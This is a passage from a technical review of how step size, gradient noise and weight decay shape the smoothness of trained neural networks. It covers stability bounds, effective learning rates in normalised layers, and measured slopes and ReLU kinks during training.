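### Stable functions of one input

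For networks with one input and one hidden layer, stability limits the whole function and not just its slopes at the training points. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry proved in 2021 that every stable perfect fit under squared loss satisfies

∫|f''(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2,

a result that Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) restate in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*. Without the weight g, the integral is the total change of slope that small weights also limit. So large steps and weight decay restrain the same kind of roughness, but large steps do so unevenly.

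The weight g(x) is the smaller of two products, one for the training inputs on each side of x. Each product is the squared share of the inputs on that side, times their average distance from x, times √(1 + m²), where m is their average value. The weight is largest near the middle of the data and falls to zero at the edges, because a hidden unit that is active on only a few examples adds little to the average curvature.

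Suppose many inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Then g is about 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.0013 at x = 0.8. With η = 0.25, the right-hand side of the inequality is 3.5, so the slope can change by at most about 25 at a single kink at x = 0, but by about 2,600 at x = 0.8. The inequality therefore restricts the function in the centre but hardly at all near the edges. It again places no limit on how steep a straight line can be, because a straight line's slope never changes.

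Qiao and colleagues drop the assumption of a perfect fit, which adds a term to the bound that grows with the training loss. They also show why stable networks cannot overfit noisy data in the interior. If n evenly spaced examples have noisy answers, neighbouring points lie about 1/n apart, but their answers differ by roughly the size of the noise. A function that passes through all of them must have slopes of order n, and its slope must change about n times, so its total change of slope is of order n². Gradient descent cannot settle on such a function unless the step size is of order 1/n² or smaller.

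With a fixed step size, the total bending in the interior stays bounded as the number of training examples, n, grows, so the function cannot fit the noise at every point. Qiao and colleagues prove that the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. With 32 times as many examples, the bound is about a quarter as large.

In an experiment with 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function, a step size of 0.4 produced a simple function with few kinks, while a step size of 0.01 produced one that followed the noise. With the larger step size, many of the network's kinks had moved outside the range of the data, so they no longer bent the function between the points. The error relative to the true function was lowest at an intermediate step size, because very large steps prevented the network from representing the tent.

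These results support the link between large steps and smoothness, but they do not cover training after a perfect fit. When the answers are noisy, large steps keep the function smooth by preventing a perfect fit, whereas the first view is about smoothing that preserves it.

### Many inputs and rarely active units

Nacson and colleagues extend the inequality to functions of several inputs, which have folds instead of kinks. They also prove that depth can change which functions networks can represent at stable minima. They give a function that networks with one hidden layer cannot stably approximate at any fixed step size, but that a network with two hidden layers can compute at a stable minimum.

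The weak restraint at the edge of the data becomes a serious problem in high dimensions, because most of the data lie near the edge. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The weight on a fold at distance t from the centre falls roughly like (1 − t)^(d+2) near the edge. In ten dimensions, this factor is about four billionths at t = 0.8, yet 89% of the ball's volume lies farther than that from the centre.

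This allows a network to have units with large weights that are active on very few examples. Liang and colleagues call the result neural shattering, because the units cut the data into small pieces. They prove that, in the worst case, the generalisation gap of stable networks cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving the gap can therefore take about 45 times as much data with ten inputs and about 10¹⁵ times as much with 100. For networks that minimise the loss with a weight penalty, the known bound on the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve the bound.

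They also trained networks on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no decay, the sharpness stayed near 2.2, as expected from the stability limit, but each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error relative to the true function was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had largely learned the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the error was 0.055. The two runs differed in both step size and decay, but the first alone shows that a large step size does not reliably prevent overfitting.

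The extreme case is when all the inputs lie on a sphere, where a plane can separate any single point from the rest. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) prove in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that a network can then fit any answers, even random ones, with very low sharpness. Their construction uses one hidden unit per example. If the sphere's radius and the example's answer are both 1, the unit can have a first-layer weight vector of length 100 that points at the example, a bias of −99 and an output weight of 1. It then outputs 100 − 99 = 1 at its own example and zero at any input not very close to it.

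The slope at that example is 100, but the squared weight gradient there is only 3. With 1,000 such examples, far enough apart that no two units overlap, and no output bias, the sharpness is 0.003. Gradient descent could settle at these weights with a step size of several hundred. This is consistent with Ma and Ying's bound because the first-layer weights are large. Limiting sharpness therefore does little to limit slopes when those weights are unconstrained.

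Real data are usually harder to cut apart. For inputs that lie in a few low-dimensional pieces, Liang and colleagues prove that the rate depends on the dimension of the pieces, not on the number of input variables. In an experiment with 50 input variables, a network trained on points from a sphere learned the noise almost completely, with an error of 1.02 against a noise variance of 1. On points from 20 lines, the error was 0.07. They also compared 30,000 MNIST images with 30,000 random Gaussian inputs. The network quickly fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs but went tens of thousands of steps without fitting it on MNIST. Stability may therefore constrain functions of real images much more than the worst case suggests, although the proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer.

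### The space between training points

Gentle slopes at the training points do not guarantee gentle slopes between them. Ma and Ying extend their argument to nearby inputs by using the first layer again. Moving an input slightly has the same effect on W₁x as keeping the input fixed and changing W₁ slightly. If the weight gradient does not grow too much under small changes of the weights, the slope stays bounded in a neighbourhood of each training point.

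But the radius of this neighbourhood is proportional to ‖x‖/‖W₁‖. In the clothing experiment, the growth of W₁ would have shrunk the radius by a factor of 2.2, for the same permitted change in the weights. To derive an error bound from the result, Ma and Ying also assume that most new inputs lie close to a training input. This is plausible if the data have few underlying dimensions. If the data have ten, halving the typical distance to the nearest training point takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

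The theorems for networks with one input answer the objection better because they also limit bending between the training points. For deep networks, the best answer so far is empirical. Gamba and colleagues measured slopes on unseen test images and on random noise far from the data. These slopes varied with network width in the same way as slopes at the training points, but averages over samples can miss rare steep places.

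A limit on the Lipschitz constant would cover every point. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (Sung, Kratsios and Forman, 2025) proves one for networks with one hidden layer by making the step size shrink quickly late in training. The weights can then change only by a limited amount, which keeps the function from becoming very steep. Under linear stability, however, a smaller step size permits a higher sharpness. In the uvx model, reducing η from 0.25 to 0.025 raises the largest stable slope from 4 to 40. Both results are upper limits, so both can be true, but neither is enough to predict whether shrinking the steps will make a particular network steeper or smoother. In small experiments, Sung and colleagues found that networks trained with constant steps were about as smooth as those trained with shrinking ones.

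## Weight decay as a control on the speed of learning

The fourth view is that weight decay improves training by changing how fast the weight vector turns, and that small weights are a by-product. In many layers of modern networks, the length of that vector has no effect on the network's function.

### Layers whose scale does not matter

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, a common type in image classifiers, takes a unit's weighted sums for a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a trainable gain and adds a trainable shift. If a unit's weighted sums for a batch of two examples are 1 and 3, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. Doubling the unit's weights changes the sums to 2 and 6, the mean to 4 and the standard deviation to 2,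 so the normalised values are still −1 and 1.

A network is scale-invariant in a set of weights if multiplying them all by any positive number leaves its function unchanged. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out that an L2 penalty on such weights cannot make the function simpler, because small weights can compute everything that large ones can. Shrinking these weights also cannot by itself reduce any slope of the function, whereas halving all the weights in the homogeneous networks of earlier sections divides every slope by a power of two.

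The direction of the weights still affects the slope. A normalised linear unit with a gain of 1 has a slope of ‖w‖/s, where s is the standard deviation of its weighted sums. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.1 along another, the slope is 0.5 when the weights point along the first axis and 10 when they point along the second. So decay can smooth a normalised layer only indirectly, by affecting the direction the weights have after training.

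### Where the norm settles

The norm of scale-invariant weights affects how fast they learn. Doubling such a weight vector w leaves the loss unchanged but halves the gradient. An SGD update is then half as long on a vector twice as long, so it turns the vector by only a quarter of the angle. The effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the weights, is therefore proportional to η/‖w‖².

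Weight decay stabilises this rate. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because moving along w changes only its length and so leaves the loss unchanged. Let g be the size of the gradient when the norm is 1, which makes it g/‖w‖ at any other norm. By Pythagoras' theorem, one step of SGD with decay gives

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²g²/‖w‖².

The first term shrinks the weights and the second lengthens them. If the tiny term in (ηλ)² is ignored, the two effects balance when 2ηλ‖w‖² = η²g²/‖w‖², or

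‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ).

An update of length ηg/‖w‖ turns the weights by about ηg/‖w‖² radians, which at this equilibrium norm equals

√(2ηλ).

For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and g = 1, the norm settles at 3.16 and the weights turn by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, per step. A layer with gradients four times as large settles at twice the norm but turns at the same speed.

Without decay, the norm keeps growing. If g stays constant, it grows like the fourth root of the number of steps t, and the turn per step falls like 1/√(2t). That is 0.01 radians after 5,000 steps but only 0.001 after 500,000. (The norm of T5 grew faster, like √t, because the length of its updates changed only slowly.)

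van Laarhoven derived the fourth-root law for the norm, and *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the effective learning rate as √(2ηλ). *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) proves that if g stays constant, the distance from this value shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ηλ)^t. With the values above, that bound halves about every 14,000 steps.

At equilibrium, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm should be √(2λ/η) in every normalised layer. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) tested this prediction on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs at a constant learning rate. The layers started with different ratios, but quickly converged to the predicted value and stayed there.

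*An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (Li and Arora, 2019) proves that weight decay can be replaced by a learning rate that grows exponentially. With plain SGD, one can divide the learning rate by (1 − ηλ)² at each step instead of multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ. The two runs then have the same weight direction, and so compute the same function, at every step. With ηλ = 0.00005, the weights in the run without decay are about 148 times as large as those in the other run after 100,000 steps. In a fully scale-invariant network, the norm is therefore no guide to smoothness unless the learning rate is also known.

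How far the weights turn at each step depends on the optimiser. AdamW's updates have a roughly fixed length, and *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives that the weights turn by about √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) radians per step, where β₁ is the momentum coefficient. For η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, this is about 0.003 radians. *Rotational Equilibrium* shows that if decay is instead added to Adam as an L2 penalty, the equilibrium norm depends on the size of the gradients. Layers with gradients of different sizes then turn at different speeds.

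### Swapping decay for a different learning rate

If decay works through the effective learning rate, runs with the same product ηλ should perform about equally well. van Laarhoven tested this with a small batch-normalised network on CIFAR-10. Under SGD, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, as predicted. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every update, λ had almost no effect, except at very large values.

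Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* by training ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 with batch normalisation in every layer except the last. Weight decay raised accuracy under SGD from 73.6% to 77.7%. Nearly all the benefit came from applying it to the normalised layers, where it cannot restrict the function. Without decay, the effective learning rate fell by a factor of ten in the first 50 epochs.

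They then trained a network without weight decay but rescaled each layer after every epoch to the norm it had in the run with decay. The rescaling itself leaves the function unchanged and affects only later updates. It closed almost the whole gap in test accuracy between training with and without decay, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest.

*Norm matters* (2018) reports the complementary experiment on VGG11, another image classifier. Adjusting the learning rate of a run without weight decay to match the effective step size of a run with it gave similar accuracy throughout training. In *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021) repeated the rescaling test on three larger image classifiers and roughly reproduced the gains from weight decay.

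These experiments are strong evidence that normalised networks do not need small weights to benefit from weight decay, but they do not rule out smoothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a higher effective learning rate helps by strengthening the regularising effect of gradient noise, and according to the third view, this noise limits the function's slopes. Weight decay could therefore make the function smoother by keeping updates large relative to the weights.

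### The same norm but different test errors

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) develop this link between decay and noise in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photographs, with small or large learning rates. After 250 epochs they lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same decay coefficient ended with the same weight norm and training loss, but those that had started with large learning rates had lower test error.

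The final norm therefore cannot explain the difference, and neither can the L2-penalized training loss. The first view could still be partly right, because two networks with equal norms can have very different weights, and the drift along the zero-loss manifold can end at different local minima. But that view would then have to explain the difference by some property of the weights other than their norm.

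D'Angelo and colleagues propose that decay keeps the noise in SGD from vanishing. Without decay, a classifier's growing scores drive the gradients of individual examples towards zero. Decay limits the scores and holds the loss above zero, even when the network classifies every training example correctly. With a large learning rate, SGD then keeps moving the weights around. They conjecture that its average position is a stationary point of the training loss plus the L2 penalty and a further term,

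ησ²‖J‖²,

where σ is the typical size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The term resembles the hidden penalty of Dherin and colleagues, which also disappears once the errors do. Here, decay keeps the errors, and hence the penalty, from disappearing.

The measurements mostly agree. To reduce the noise, the researchers averaged the weights over recent steps. On CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.001, the averaged network's test error was 33% without decay and 34% with λ = 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same decay cut the error from 25% to 11%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the size of J fell steadily as ηλ rose, but the test error was lowest near ηλ = 0.005 and rose beyond that.

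The slow drift described in the first view also depends on ηλ, so it could produce part of the same pattern. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the drift takes about 100,000 steps, so the 100 epochs of training may have been too short for it.

D'Angelo and colleagues also trained scale-invariant ResNets, resetting the weights to norm 1 after each step to separate the effect of noise from that of the falling norm. The learning rate in the first phase still affected the final test error, which was again lowest at an intermediate rate. Changes in the norm therefore cannot have caused these differences in test error. The noise explanation does not require scale invariance either, since weight decay with a large learning rate also kept the training loss above zero in a VGG network without batch normalisation.

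When the researchers continued training with small steps instead of averaging the weights, the order reversed, and networks from runs with larger learning rates ended with a larger J. They suggest that lowering the learning rate changes the noise and therefore the penalty. The conjecture may still be right, but it does not yet predict a network's Jacobian after the usual reduction in learning rate.

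The conjecture also concerns derivatives with respect to the weights, not the inputs. Ma and Ying's bound relates the two kinds of derivative, but it includes the norm of the first layer. If that layer is normalised, halving its weights doubles the gradient with respect to them but leaves the slope with respect to the inputs unchanged, so J can change even when the function does not. D'Angelo and colleagues did not measure local slopes, so smoothing is a plausible consequence of their account rather than a finding.

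### Language models that never fit their training data

Large language models rarely interpolate during their main training. They often see most of their text only once, so their loss on training text is usually close to their loss on new text. D'Angelo and colleagues studied this case with GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps. The two losses were nearly equal with or without decay, so decay had no overfitting to prevent. But decay coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3 both gave a lower final training loss than no decay.

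They traced the improvement to the effective learning rate, which for AdamW is roughly η/‖w‖. They trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at each step to match the effective rate of a decayed run. In 32-bit arithmetic, this reproduced the decayed run's whole loss curve. Decay had raised the effective rate, which speeds up progress but also adds noise. The decayed models therefore had a higher loss for much of training, and their loss fell below the undecayed model's only near the end, when the learning-rate schedule reduced the noise.

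The matched run diverged in the 16-bit format bfloat16, so decay also had a numerical benefit. In another experiment with longer passages of text, all three undecayed runs with a learning rate of 0.001 diverged late in training in bfloat16, while 32-bit training remained stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 prevented the divergence but slowed learning. Decay made it possible to train at the higher rate and gave a better final loss.

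The claim that decay smooths a function after interpolation does not directly apply to such a model, because there is no set of zero-loss weights to drift along and each new batch of text continues to produce gradients. One could instead ask whether, at equal loss, a model trained with decay has gentler slopes than one trained without it. Words are discrete, so the slopes would have to be taken with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. But training also changes the embeddings, and if a normalisation layer directly follows them, halving every embedding doubles the slopes without changing the model's predictions. A fair comparison would therefore have to measure changes relative to the length of the embeddings. The original claim could apply if the model is later trained for many passes on a small data set.

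The learning-rate schedule can also change the norm late in training. Most runs lower η towards the end, and the equilibrium norm of a normalised layer depends on η. Under SGD, if g stays constant and η falls by a factor of 100, this norm falls by a factor of about 3.2 and the equilibrium ratio of gradient to weight rises tenfold. The actual weights lag behind this equilibrium because a smaller η also slows their approach to it.

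Defazio uses this to explain a rise in gradients near the end of long training runs. In a language model with 120 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the gradient norm more than doubled. Multiplying the decay coefficient by η/η_max, where η_max is the highest learning rate in the schedule, keeps the equilibrium ratio constant. With this correction, the rise largely disappeared, the weight norm became much steadier and the loss was lower. The theory assumes that normalisation directly follows each layer. This is often untrue in transformers, but the correction worked there too.

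*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) tested the same correction with Muon on language models of 72 to 930 million parameters. Under constant decay, the size of the weights peaked early and then fell steadily. With the correction, it settled at a roughly constant value. The largest model needed about 30% fewer steps with the correction to reach the same loss (264,000 instead of 374,000), so letting the weights shrink further made training worse in these runs.

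Apte's explanation is that constant decay pulls the weights away from the minimum of the loss. For example, if the loss is ½(w − 1)² and λ = 0.1, gradient descent with constant decay ends at w = 0.91 instead of 1. Another explanation is the effective learning rate. When η falls to a tenth of its peak, the equilibrium turn per step falls to about 32% of its peak value under constant decay, but to 10% under corrected decay, so the corrected run may end with less noise. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but neither involves a smoother function.

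### When shrinking raises or lowers sharpness

Weight decay can make the loss flatter or sharper, depending on how the sharpness changes with the norm. In the model f(x) = uvx, the sharpness at a perfect fit is u² + v², and reducing both weights by 1% lowers this quantity by about 2%. Reducing scale-invariant weights by 1% instead raises the sharpness by about 2%, although the function stays the same.

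Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, studied networks without assuming scale invariance. They trained them on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. In a fully connected network with a step size of η = 0.02, the sharpness would normally rise to about 2/η = 100. A simple calculation suggests that a decay coefficient of 0.02 should lower this only to 99.98, but the sharpness settled near 80.

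They explain this by two opposing effects. Training on the loss tends to raise the sharpness, while decay moves the weights towards the origin, which lowers the sharpness if sharpness increases with the size of the weights. When decay is strong enough, it stops the rise before the sharpness reaches 2/η. The loss still went up on some steps and down on others, which is typical of the edge of stability. In convolutional networks, decay slowed the rise and damped the oscillations, but the sharpness still reached about 2/η.

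The same study found that stronger decay also lowered the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the weight gradients of the fully connected network. Combined with smaller first-layer weights, smaller weight gradients would imply gentler input slopes at the training points. Decay could therefore make the function smoother in a way that the effective learning rate alone would not. But Saether and colleagues did not measure input slopes, and their experiments used small networks without gradient noise.

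In normalised layers, strong decay can make training unstable. *Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) proves that the curvature with respect to scale-invariant weights is proportional to 1/‖w‖². Suppose the sharpness is 8 at a norm of 3.16 and the step size is 0.1, so the stability limit on sharpness is 2/0.1 = 20. If decay then shrinks the weights to a norm of 2 without changing their direction, the sharpness reaches 20. Any further shrinkage makes the updates overshoot, and the loss can suddenly jump.

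The equilibrium formula suggests why this can happen after a network has fitted its data. The equilibrium norm falls with g, which can become very small near a perfect fit. Decay then keeps shrinking the weights until the updates become unstable.

Li and colleagues tested the effect on MNIST by training the same network with and without normalisation. Stronger decay caused loss spikes only in the normalised versions, and the spikes occurred when the norm stayed below a critical value they had derived. Stronger decay also caused more frequent spikes in a ResNet-50 and in a transformer with 187 million parameters, where they tried coefficients of 0.5 and 1, well above the typical 0.1. Turning off decay in the transformer's feedforward layers led to fewer spikes and a lower training loss. Practical transformers are not strictly scale-invariant, so the theory fits them only approximately.

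These opposite effects make raw sharpness a poor way to compare runs with different norms. Bjorck and colleagues found that standard sharpness measures gave wrong or inconsistent rankings. By one measure, image classifiers trained without weight decay were flatter than those trained with it, even though they generalised worse. When the researchers instead perturbed each weight in proportion to its size, loss rose more in the networks trained without weight decay, consistent with their worse test accuracy.

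### Where the size of the weights still matters

Few practical networks are scale-invariant in every layer. The output layer usually has no normalisation after it, so halving its weights and biases halves the scores and their slopes. But this doesn't change a classifier's decisions, which may be why decay on the last layer had so little effect on accuracy in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

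Bjorck and colleagues also found that most of the growth in their image classifiers' total norm came from gradients that pointed partly along the weights. Scale-invariant weights cannot have such gradients, which suggests that much of the growth came from the output layer and other parameters outside normalisation. A plot of the total norm can therefore mix changes that affect the scores with changes that do not.

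The best evidence that decay directly affects slopes comes from networks without normalisation. Zhang and colleagues found this effect with K-FAC, an optimiser that scales its updates using an approximation to the curvature. With one version of K-FAC, decay acts approximately like a penalty on the network's average squared output. For a linear network f(x) = Jx, with uncorrelated inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, this average equals the sum of the squared entries of the input Jacobian J, so decay penalises slopes directly. The equality does not hold for nonlinear networks.

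Weight decay nevertheless had a large effect in measurements on nonlinear networks. With K-FAC, it reduced the sum of squared entries of the input Jacobian from 498 to 51 in VGG16 and from 2,115 to 64 in ResNet32. With SGD, the sum fell from 564 to 142 in VGG16 and from 2,765 to 1,074 in ResNet32. The square root of this sum measures the network's slope, which was 3.1 times smaller in VGG16 and 5.7 times smaller in ResNet32 with K-FAC, and 2.0 and 1.6 times smaller with SGD.

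The test accuracies of ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, suggest that the reason decay helps depends on both the optimiser and the architecture:

| Optimiser | Batch normalisation | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | No | 85.5% | 86.6% |
| SGD | Yes | 86.1% | 90.7% |
| K-FAC | No | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| K-FAC | Yes | 89.9% | 90.9% |

Under SGD, weight decay helped about four times as much with normalisation as without it, which fits the effective learning rate account. With K-FAC, the gain was larger without normalisation, where decay can reduce slopes directly. The effective learning rate account cannot explain this larger gain, because in an idealised form of K-FAC the effective learning rate does not depend on the norm of normalised weights.

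Zhang and colleagues measured the slopes of the classifiers' scores, and a penalty on squared outputs can reduce those slopes simply by shrinking all the scores. They did not report slopes relative to the gaps between scores, so it is unclear how much of the reduction made the classifiers' decisions more stable. Shrinking the scores alone could not have raised test accuracy by five points, but the experiment does not show whether gentler slopes caused the gain.

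## Measured slopes during and after fitting

The four views predict different slopes after the fit. If weight decay smooths the function, slopes should fall. If a classifier's weights keep growing, the slopes of its scores should rise, though perhaps more slowly than the gaps between the scores. A limit set by the step size should keep slopes low with or without weight decay. Control over the speed of learning need not affect slopes directly. Few researchers have followed slopes through training, and their results seem at first to conflict.

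### Slopes that keep rising

Khromov and Singh, who made the most extensive measurements, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 short signals in ten classes, using cross-entropy and no weight decay. During training, the steepest slope at the training points grew by a factor of 63 with 256 hidden units and 40 with 65,536. The product of the layers' spectral norms grew by a factor of 66 in the narrow network, about as much as the slope, but by only 10 in the wide one, far less than the slope.

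Their figures show the slopes still growing late in training, though more slowly, and not levelling off as they describe. In one run of the narrow network, the steepest slope was 0.4 at the start, 8.0 after 5,000 epochs, 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000. From epoch 2,500 onwards, slopes in this network grew roughly in proportion to t^0.46, so each doubling of the training time t raised them by about 38%. The curve looks flat on an ordinary plot because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

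The slope also grew much faster than the logarithmic rate that Lyu and Li's theorem predicts for scores in the long run. It rose by 95% between epochs 10,000 and 50,000, whereas growth proportional to ln t would have raised it by 17%. The network was probably still far from the limit that the theorem describes.

The growth rates that Khromov and Singh fitted to the late part of each run imply these increases per doubling of training time:

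| Network and data | Loss | Steepest slope | Average slope | Product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST1D | Cross-entropy | 38% | 36% | 51% |
| One hidden layer, MNIST1D | Squared | 54% | 43% | 74% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 22% | 22% | 16% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 40% | 39% | 160-fold |

Under squared loss, the network's slopes may have risen because it was still reducing its training errors. Fitting 4,000 examples with ten outputs each means satisfying 40,000 equations, and this network had only 12,800 weights. Khromov and Singh estimate that a network of this type needs about 800 hidden units to fit the data under squared loss, and this one had 256. The result would otherwise look important, because squared loss ties the outputs to fixed targets and so prevents the scores from growing indefinitely.

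The ImageNet run does not isolate growth after the fit either, because it lasted 90 epochs, and ResNet50 usually still misclassifies many training images at that point. The learning rate also fell tenfold every 30 epochs, which on the third view allows steeper functions. Between epochs 60 and 90, the fitted rates imply that the steepest slope rose by about 22% and the product of spectral norms about 19-fold. Slopes rose even though this run used an ordinary weight decay of 0.0001. Khromov and Singh report the same upward trend in a vision transformer, an image classifier built on self-attention, but they trained it only once.

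Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models SGD as a random process in continuous time and tracks an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The thesis lists unbounded growth near convergence among the theory's implications. This agrees with the direction of the measurements, but in the ResNet50 run an upper bound grew much faster than the slopes themselves. Gamba and colleagues found that slopes rise only slowly after the fit.

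All the slopes in the table are for raw outputs, so for the classifiers trained with cross-entropy they include any general growth of the scores. The raw slope of the two-weight classifier in section 4 increased, but its slope relative to its smaller score decreased. Khromov and Singh did not divide slopes by the gaps between scores, so their measurements don't rule out the same pattern in their networks.

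They did measure the slopes of the probabilities that one network computed from its scores, and these were much smaller. But the slopes of probabilities still depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling the weight in the one-weight classifier from 6.9 to 13.8 leaves its decisions unchanged, but the slope of the probability falls from 0.007 to 0.000014 at the training example and rises from 1.7 to 3.5 at the decision boundary.

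### Steepness that the data require

Part of the measured rise comes from fitting the data, because a network with standard initial weights starts out almost constant and has to become steeper to fit them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* with ten points on a parabola. They trained a network without weight decay and followed it until it nearly fitted the points. The network began close to zero everywhere, and its curve bent gradually towards the points while staying about as short as its training error allowed.

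Deeper networks start out even flatter. According to the trends that Khromov and Singh fitted to small networks, the steepest slope of a network with five hidden layers is about a tenth that of a network with two at the start of training, but more than six times as large at the end. Comparing a network's slope with its initial slope is therefore a poor way to judge what happens after interpolation.

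Fitting more data also requires a steeper function. When Khromov and Singh trained the 256-unit network on n = 100 to n = 4,000 examples, the steepest slope grew roughly as n^0.37, or about fourfold. With more examples, two similar inputs are more likely to need different answers, and when they do, the function has to change quickly between them.

Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained convolutional networks of many widths. As the proportion of shuffled labels rose, the networks' steepest slope first increased and then, past a certain level, fell, which they attribute to the networks no longer being able to memorise the labels. If every label is 1 or −1 at random and a network cannot memorise them, the best it can do under squared loss is output 0 everywhere, which gives a slope of zero. A gentle slope at the end of training can therefore mean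 either a smooth fit or a failure to fit. Wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

Dherin and colleagues found instead that the average squared slope of ResNet18 fell as the proportion of wrong labels rose from 0% to 25%. They measured each network when its test accuracy was highest, while Khromov and Singh trained until the gradient was small or a time limit ran out. Networks often reach their best test accuracy before they memorise wrong labels, so the two studies may have measured different stages of training.

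### Kinks that move to the decision boundary

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, did not measure slopes but estimated how many kinks, the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear regions, lie near an input. They placed 50 points around the input, usually at a distance of 0.005, and passed them through the network. At each layer they counted the units that were active for some of the points and inactive for others, since each such unit has a kink between those points.

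They repeated this during training for around a thousand training examples, and for test examples and random inputs. The counts typically went through three phases:

- Soon after the start, the number of kinks near the data fell, although this phase was missing in some networks with large initial weights.
- It then rose, generally until the network had fitted its training data.
- Long after the fit, it fell again.

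In the last phase the count also fell around random inputs. To find where the kinks had gone, the researchers computed all the linear regions exactly on two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks trained on MNIST. The kinks had gathered around the decision boundary. Late in one run, two squares near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same size farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. The slopes were also steepest near the boundary.

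A function with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has two training examples, at x = −1 and x = 1, and gives them scores of −3 and 3. The line f(x) = 3x produces these scores with a slope of 3 everywhere. Another function that produces them stays at −3 until x = −0.25, rises with slope 12 until x = 0.25, and stays at 3 after that, so its slope at both examples is 0.

Any continuous function with these two scores must rise by 6 between the examples, so if it is flatter near them, it must be steeper somewhere in between. From the line to the second function, the slope at the training points falls from 3 to 0 while the Lipschitz constant rises from 3 to 12. Both functions change sign at x = 0, so the classifier's decisions stay the same.

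In this example, the smallest possible weight penalty is 6 for the straight line and 24 for the steeper function, according to Savarese and colleagues' formula for networks with one hidden layer. Weight decay would therefore work against kinks moving towards the boundary here, although the comparison could differ in deeper networks or with many inputs.

Humayun and colleagues saw the kinks move away from the data in several networks trained without weight decay, including convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, so this movement does not require decay. Their MNIST runs did use decay, with a coefficient of 0.01. They also varied the strength of decay, but describe the outcome inconsistently. In the main text, they report that decay can hasten or delay the late fall in kinks, depending on its strength. In an appendix, they report that more decay delays or removes the fall and also lowers the earlier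 peak. Stronger decay should always speed up a simple drift towards smaller weights, so neither description fits such a drift.

Batch normalisation largely prevented kinks from moving away from the data late in training. It centres each unit's weighted sums on the current batch, which tends to keep the unit's kink among the training examples. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, the number of kinks near the data kept rising. A late fall in this number may therefore be uncommon in standard image classifiers, most of which use batch normalisation. The fall appeared in two transformers, one trained on modular addition and the other on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works.

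In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the fall came earlier with larger batches, and Humayun and colleagues suggest that this was because the gradients were less noisy. That would be a problem for the third view, which holds that noise smooths the function. But they compared the runs by number of steps, and a batch of 512 contains eight times as many examples as a batch of 64. The fall may have come earlier simply because the network had made more passes through the data.

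Growing scores alone can raise the raw slopes but not the kink counts, because scaling up the output layer's weights does not move any kinks. The counts also do not depend on the attacks used to test robustness, which van den Beemt and colleagues later found to be misleading. But a count ignores the size of each kink, so a function can have fewer kinks near an example and still be steeper there.

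The maximum slope at the training points can also keep rising while most points become flatter. In most of Khromov and Singh's runs, however, the average slope grew almost as fast as the maximum, so their data show no general flattening around the training points, at least in raw scores. In their toy problem, the steepest training points lay close to the boundary. When they used a standard attack to alter the training images of six CIFAR-10 networks slightly, the steepest slope changed by no more than 6%, as one would expect if some training images already lay in the steepest areas.

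### When fewer kinks imply gentler slopes

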